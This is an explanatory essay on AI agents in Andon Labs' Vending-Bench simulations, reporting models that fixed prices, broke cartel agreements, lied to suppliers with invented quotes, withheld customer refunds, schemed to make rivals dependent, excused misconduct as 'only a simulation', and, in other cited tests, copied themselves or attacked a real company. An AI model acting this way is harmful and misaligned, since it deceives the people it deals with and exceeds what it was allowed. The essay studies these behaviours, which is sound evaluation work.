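In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine in San Francisco for one simulated year. It searches the internet for wholesalers, orders by email, moves stock from a storeroom to the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. The model pays $2 a day for the site, and the run ends early if it misses more than ten payments in a row. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or try to swap one product for another. Deliveries come late, good suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A full run takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages.

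Under its instructions, the language model must maximise its profits and bank balance, and only the balance at the end of the year counts, so any stock still unsold then is worth nothing. Leftover capital was also worth nothing to the agent in the growth model, and like that agent, the language model should stop investing and sell what it has before the year ends.

Vending-Bench Arena places vending machines run by different models at the same location. The models can email one another, trade goods and send money, but each is scored on its own balance. According to Inc. Russia, the models in the July 2026 round knew that their rivals were AI systems but saw them only under human pseudonyms. They could also send complaints to management, which accepted every complaint but never acted on any.

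The table shows average final balances for models that ran a machine alone. The Claude models come from Anthropic, the GPT models from OpenAI and Grok from xAI.

| Model | Runs | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | $7,524 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 | $8,018 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 | $9,235 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | $9,619 |
| Grok 4.7 | 6 | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5 | $11,182 |
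| GPT-6 Sol | 6 | $14,428 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5 | $15,515 |

Small gaps between scores in this table mean little. Andon Labs reports margins of ±$2,094 for Opus 5 and ±$1,181 for Opus 4.7, whose scores differ by only $245. The overall rise is clearer, with the best score growing by about $822 a month.

Two Claude models fell short of that trend. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) lists the mistakes that held Opus 4.8 back. The model sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated, and often left its machine mostly empty. It did much better when set to reason less. Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning filled the model's working memory, so that it had to summarise and discard its earlier work more than twice as often. The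 next model, Fable 5, also earned less than Opus 4.7 at every level of reasoning.

Another simulated business suggests that such models are far from running a company well. *CEO-BENCH*, a test by researchers at Princeton University, starts each model with $1 million. According to *CEO-BENCH* (2026), only Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 finished with more than that, and a program that followed fixed rules beat every model. Two of those three had disappointing results in the vending machine simulation, so one simulation is a poor guide to general business skill. Because these models miss a great deal of profit they could earn without cheating, results about optimal agents, such as those on POWER, can't simply be applied to them.

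### Cartels and broken truces

Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel in the Arena without being told to. It recruited all three of its rivals, including an older Claude model and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to the website Claude World. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3 and that the model praised its own "pricing coordination". Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview also formed cartels. GPT-5.5 did too in its first Arena runs, though it otherwise behaved honestly.

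Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than those earlier Claude models, but it did so knowingly. In one run it considered whether a rival might report it for collusion, concluded that the rules allowed the deal, accepted it and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also threatened rivals with a price war if they charged less than the agreed prices, and at other times it divided up the market with them.

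Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena runs in which Fable 5 competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 finished last and was the only model that proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. GPT-5.5 had joined cartels before, so its refusals may have depended on which rivals it faced or how they presented the offer.

In other business simulations that Andon Labs runs internally, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Part of the reason may be that Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents. The share of those emails that concerned coordination was also more than twice as high. A gap this large would arise by chance about 10% of the time if the two models were equally likely to form cartels.

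In July, Opus 5 faced GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Inc. Russia reports that Sol proposed the first cartel. Water cost $1.50 a bottle wholesale, and Sol suggested that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and Opus 5 matched the lower price the next day. Sol then complained to the management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus 5.

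A hypothetical example shows how much a machine can gain by undercutting its rivals by one cent. Suppose 90 people a day buy the cheapest water and divide evenly between the three machines when prices are equal. At $2.15, each machine sells 30 bottles and earns $19.50. A machine that alone charges $2.14 sells all 90 and earns $57.60, a gain of $38.10. If the others match its price the next day, each machine earns $19.20, so the undercutter then loses only 30 cents a day. A price war down to $1.60 would leave it with just $3 a day, and three days of that would wipe out the gain. The incentive to undercut is therefore much larger when rivals merely match a cut, as Opus 5 did, than when they retaliate harder, as the Q-learning algorithms did.

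Every model in the Arena also knows when the year will end, which makes such truces more fragile. A model that reasons carefully should expect its rivals to cheat near the end, so it may cheat earlier.

Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six July runs and broke 11 agreements. Sol broke two and Kimi K3 one. While still negotiating, Opus 5 sometimes planned to break a promise and undercut the others on the most profitable products.

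The latest models to compete have been more restrained about colluding. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (late September 2026), none of the three colluded.

| Arena round | Result | Price-fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 earned more | Both models took part |
| Opus 4.8, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 earned least | Opus 4.8 took part, but less often than earlier Claude models |
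| Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 (5 runs) | Fable 5 earned least | Fable 5 proposed it, Opus 4.8 accepted, GPT-5.5 never did |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Kimi K3 (6 runs) | About $7,400, $7,000 and $3,200 | Opus 5 took part in every run, and all three broke agreements |
| GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 (4 runs) | $10,530, $8,094 and $7,930 | None |

The July balances come from TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. Opus 5 came second in that round, about $400 behind Sol, which broke far fewer agreements. The $11,182 figure is Opus 5's average from running a machine alone. Some press reports confused the two results. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), for example, describes the July competition but gives $11,182 as Opus 5's winning balance, which wrongly implies that the model that broke the most agreements won.

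### Lies to suppliers and unpaid refunds

Deceiving a supplier is simpler than running a cartel because it needs no partner. Opus 4.6 told one supplier that it was a loyal customer, buying more than 500 units a month exclusively from them. It had been buying from others too, and it placed only one more order with that supplier. The claim got it a 40% discount, according to Claude World. Opus 4.6 also quoted competitors' prices for crisps, but those prices appeared nowhere in the simulation. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 also invented quotes, and Fable 5 told a supplier that a rival distributor was cheaper.

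If a 40% discount cuts the wholesale cost of a bottle from $1.50 to 90 cents, the profit on a bottle that sells for $2.15 rises from 65 cents to $1.25. A model that can get the discount by writing one false sentence has a strong incentive to write it, and the supplier in the simulation has no way to check whether it is true.

Honest bargaining can also work. GPT-5.5 cited only prices it had seen, and it beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena. But when each ran a machine alone, Opus 4.7 ended with about $3,400 more. These comparisons can't show whether lying increased profits, because the models also differ in how well they choose products, avoid fraud and keep the machine stocked.

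Andon Labs found no instance of Opus 4.8 lying to suppliers or seeking power over rivals. The improvement did not last, and Andon Labs reports that all three models tested in September deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories and insisted that suppliers had agreed to terms they had not accepted. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of saying nothing when a shipment arrived twice.

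Some models also treated customers badly. Opus 4.6 listed avoiding refunds among its successful strategies for the year and estimated that this had saved hundreds of dollars. Opus 4.7 received hundreds of refund requests and paid none, while GPT-5.5 paid all of its requests. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in total over its six Arena runs and Sol paid $655. Opus 5 ignored customers' emails but did not lie to them directly. In one run, it reasoned that replying would use up money and tokens, while silence carried no clear penalty.

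On these figures, Opus 5 saved about $108 a run compared with Sol, or about 1.5% of its final balance. The saving is too small to explain much about the results, and Opus 5 would have finished second without it, but it does show that a model may stop treating customers fairly for a small gain.

### Controlling what a rival can sell

Some of the models tried to gain influence over their rivals' businesses, which is closer to power-seeking than lying about prices. Opus 4.6 sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it several simulated months later. When rivals ran short of stock, it sold them chocolate bars at a large markup.

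Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer so that it could decide what the competitor charged. Andon Labs quotes its reasoning that it could make a profit while "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Opus 5 also began to sell goods wholesale. It offered discounts only to rivals that kept their retail prices where it wanted them, and threatened those that refused with a price war.

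Reselling goods to a rival at a markup could be profitable, and it is another case of raising rivals' costs. Suppose an agent buys water at $1.50 a bottle and sells it to a rival at $1.80. The agent earns 30 cents on every bottle the rival sells. It can also undercut the rival and still make a profit, because the rival loses money at any price below $1.80.

The plan works only while the rival buys from the agent. Every model in the simulation can search for suppliers, so a competent rival would soon find water at $1.50 again. That limits what Fable 5 could have gained and may be why Andon Labs reports the episode as a plan. An agent that controlled the only source of water could make such a plan work without deception.

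Opus 5 also planned to install a second vending machine, although its task was to run one. Of everything the models did, this looks the most like the accumulation in the growth model, because the second machine's only purpose was to bring in more money. But the simulation rewards a larger balance, so we can't infer from this plan whether Opus 5 would expand a business whose owner cared about something else.

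### Were these steps a means to profit?

The model's final goal in these simulations is a larger balance, although money is a resource in most settings. A high balance therefore doesn't show whether a model seeks resources as a means to its goal. Cartels, false quotes and rivals that depend on the model are better evidence, because the score doesn't count any of them directly.

In their written reasoning, the models mostly present these steps as ways to earn more. Fable 5 described one scheme as risky collusion but wrote that the payoff "could be significant". In another case it wrote that a deal would improve its margins. This reasoning may not show what caused the behaviour, since a model can write a sensible reason for something it would have done anyway.

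Their restraint also depended on the expected consequences. When Opus 4.8 turned down a cartel, its stated reason was that colluding was risky and probably against the rules. Andon Labs concludes that the model's good behaviour came more from fear of consequences than from ethics, and contrasts it with an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote that integrity mattered more than short-term gains. If so, Opus 4.8's misconduct and restraint were both instrumental, and changing the chance of punishment would change its behaviour. Andon Labs could test this by having the management sometimes act on complaints. In the two-good market described earlier, penalties changed behaviour much more than a written ban did.

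Fable 5 was the only model that proposed cartels, and it earned the least. Its proposals could still have been instrumental, because it may have expected the cartels to help and been wrong. It might also have earned even less without them, since its results were mediocre when it ran a business alone.

A cartel could also hurt the model that starts it if a competitor refuses to join. Suppose two machines in the made-up water market agree on $2.15 and the third charges $2.14. The third sells all 90 bottles and earns $57.60 a day, while the other two earn nothing until they cut their prices. GPT-5.5 refused every offer from Fable 5, so it was free to undercut a cartel in this way. Price-fixing is worth little unless every seller agrees, and a skilled profit-maximiser would have noticed this after the first refusal.

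That leaves open whether Fable 5 miscalculated or followed a habit. Andon Labs believes that models want to misbehave when their training environments reward it. A model trained on many tasks where collusion or bluffing raised its score might keep doing both where they don't help, much as the agents in the maze kept collecting keys after they had enough. To distinguish habit from miscalculation, the experimenter could give each machine its own customers, so that rivals' prices no longer affected its sales. A model that still proposed a price floor would then be doing so without any benefit to its score.

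The runs also can't show convergence, because every model had the same final goal. A better test would give models different goals, such as making money, selling as much fruit as possible, or keeping one group of customers happy. If models with all these goals tried to control their rivals' supplies, that would support Bostrom's thesis much more directly than more runs scored on the bank balance.

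### Orders to make money

The instructions encourage ruthless behaviour. The model is told that it will be judged solely on its final balance, and in at least some runs it was also told to "do whatever it takes" to increase that balance. One reader of Andon Labs' comparison of Opus 4.7 with GPT-5.5 thought these instructions made the results hard to interpret. Another replied that a model meant to have ethical commitments of its own should keep them under exactly this kind of pressure.

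A third view compared the simulation to *Diplomacy*, a board game in which players form and betray alliances. An honest person can play it well, and perhaps an honest model can too. The objection is that *Diplomacy* players have all agreed to play a game of deception, while nobody told the models that lying was part of running a vending machine. Many people would refund customers even in a simulation scored only on profit.

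GPT-5.5's behavior is the best evidence against the claim that the instructions produced the misconduct. It had the same instructions as Opus 4.7, but it quoted real prices, paid refunds and finished ahead in the Arena. An instruction to make money therefore doesn't force a model to cheat, though it may make cheating more likely. Fish and colleagues found that small changes in a prompt could change prices substantially, and Andon Labs has not reported a comparison in which the same model runs the same business with an added instruction to obey the law.

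Some readers also asked why models should be held to a higher standard than human traders, who bluff suppliers every day. That objection is reasonable for bluffing, but less so for price-fixing, which is a crime in many countries. In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then later considered proposing it as "market stabilization". Companies that let models set real prices will also tell them to raise profit, probably without listing everything they shouldn't do, so the test resembles how such systems are likely to be used.

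### Knowing that it is a simulation

The models often recognised that they were in a simulation, and some used this to excuse their conduct. Fable 5 wrote that it could reasonably skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". If a model cheats only because it believes no real person will suffer, its conduct is weak evidence of what it would do in a real shop.

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, accepts that the setting is artificial but doesn't think this makes the results irrelevant. He argues that people who play a violent video game know it is a game, but that nobody has shown that current models can reliably tell a simulation from the real world. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports the same argument but emphasizes whether the distinction between simulation and reality limits what models do.

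This reply is a valid warning, because a model that mistook a real business for a test would have the same excuse. But the reply doesn't show that the model would make that mistake often, and an occasional error would matter much less than a general willingness to cheat.

The transcripts also suggest that a model's awareness of being in a simulation can improve its behavior as well as worsen it. Opus 4.8 sometimes wondered what punishments the designers might have programmed, and behaved better as a result. In the energy-gathering test described earlier, telling GPT-4o that it was playing a simulation game reduced its attacks, though the sample was very small. So a model doesn't necessarily behave worse in a simulation than it would in reality.

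Andon Labs noticed that what Fable 5 refused to do did not depend on how serious the harm was. It lied and fixed prices, but it would not commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to get it to. Andon Labs suggests that the model avoids misconduct others can easily detect, but calls this idea speculative. Another possibility is that its training covered fraud more thoroughly than price-fixing. Neither explanation is consistent with the model treating every action as acceptable because the business is simulated.

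Real deployments would be better evidence, but so far they have revealed different weaknesses. In December 2025, Anthropic and the *Wall Street Journal* let Claude run a kiosk in the newspaper's offices with $1,000. According to Futurism, it bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ruined the business. That agent had no competitors to fix prices with, so its failure isn't evidence for or against the Arena results.

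### How much a few runs can show

Andon Labs typically gives each model five or six runs alone and publishes Arena results based on four to six runs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses the leaderboard's five-run averages as the headline scores on its *Vending-Bench 2* page. Each run covers a simulated year and produces thousands of messages, which gives many chances to observe a behaviour. But events within a run depend on one another, so fifty messages about one cartel don't count as fifty separate cases of collusion.

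GPT-6 Sol won three of the four Arena games in September, but this could be luck. If the three models were equally good, one of them would still win at least three of four games a third of the time. Sol's balance was more than $2,400 ahead of both rivals, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but four games are too few to rule it out.

Another problem with the Arena is that a model's behaviour depends on its opponents. Opus 4.8 accepted cartels when Fable 5 offered them, and it might have proposed more itself if its rivals had proposed fewer. GPT-5.5 joined cartels in one set of runs and refused them in another. Cartel counts therefore reflect the particular group of models as much as any one model in it.

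Andon Labs cautions against reading too much into one evaluation, and its researchers don't think the results justify a confident ranking of models by trustworthiness. But a handful of runs is enough to show that models can lie to suppliers or fix prices when their instructions mention neither, and several models did one or the other in separate rounds over most of a year.

Developers have taken the results seriously enough to discuss them. Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview with Andon Labs' founders, notes that Andon Labs was the only outside tester with its own section in the Mythos Preview system card, the developer's report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 also treats poor resistance to hostile agents as a weakness, which fits that model's losses to fraudulent suppliers. But developers' overall measures can give a different impression from a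 single test. TechFeed notes that days before press reports about the July Arena, Anthropic said Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. A model that rarely deceives people in ordinary conversation may still do so when a profit depends on it.

### Evidence from other tests

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, introduced InstrumentalEval, a set of tasks designed to reveal instrumental goals in language models. They wanted to compare models trained directly by reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o1, with models trained mainly on human feedback. They expected the first group to pursue such goals more, because their training rewards results and may favour unexpected ways of getting them. In one example, a model told to make money tried to copy itself.

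Self-copying is more surprising than price-fixing, and it is on Omohundro's list of things a goal-directed machine would do. It is weaker evidence of how a model would behave over a year, because the model doesn't have to deal with the consequences. A test of self-copying also needs a control in which a copy could earn nothing. If the model copied itself just as often in the control, the goal of making money would not explain the behaviour.

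A system card that Anthropic published in June 2026 describes agents shutting down other agents that shared their resources. The agents may have been removing competition for a limited supply, as Leibo and colleagues' apple gatherers did. As with the gatherers, it would help to check whether the agents left one another alone when there was enough for all of them. If they did, scarcity would be a good explanation; otherwise, they might have been removing whatever they took for clutter.

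None of these tests harmed an outside business. However, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents being tested had attacked a real company, apparently mainly to find out how they would be scored.
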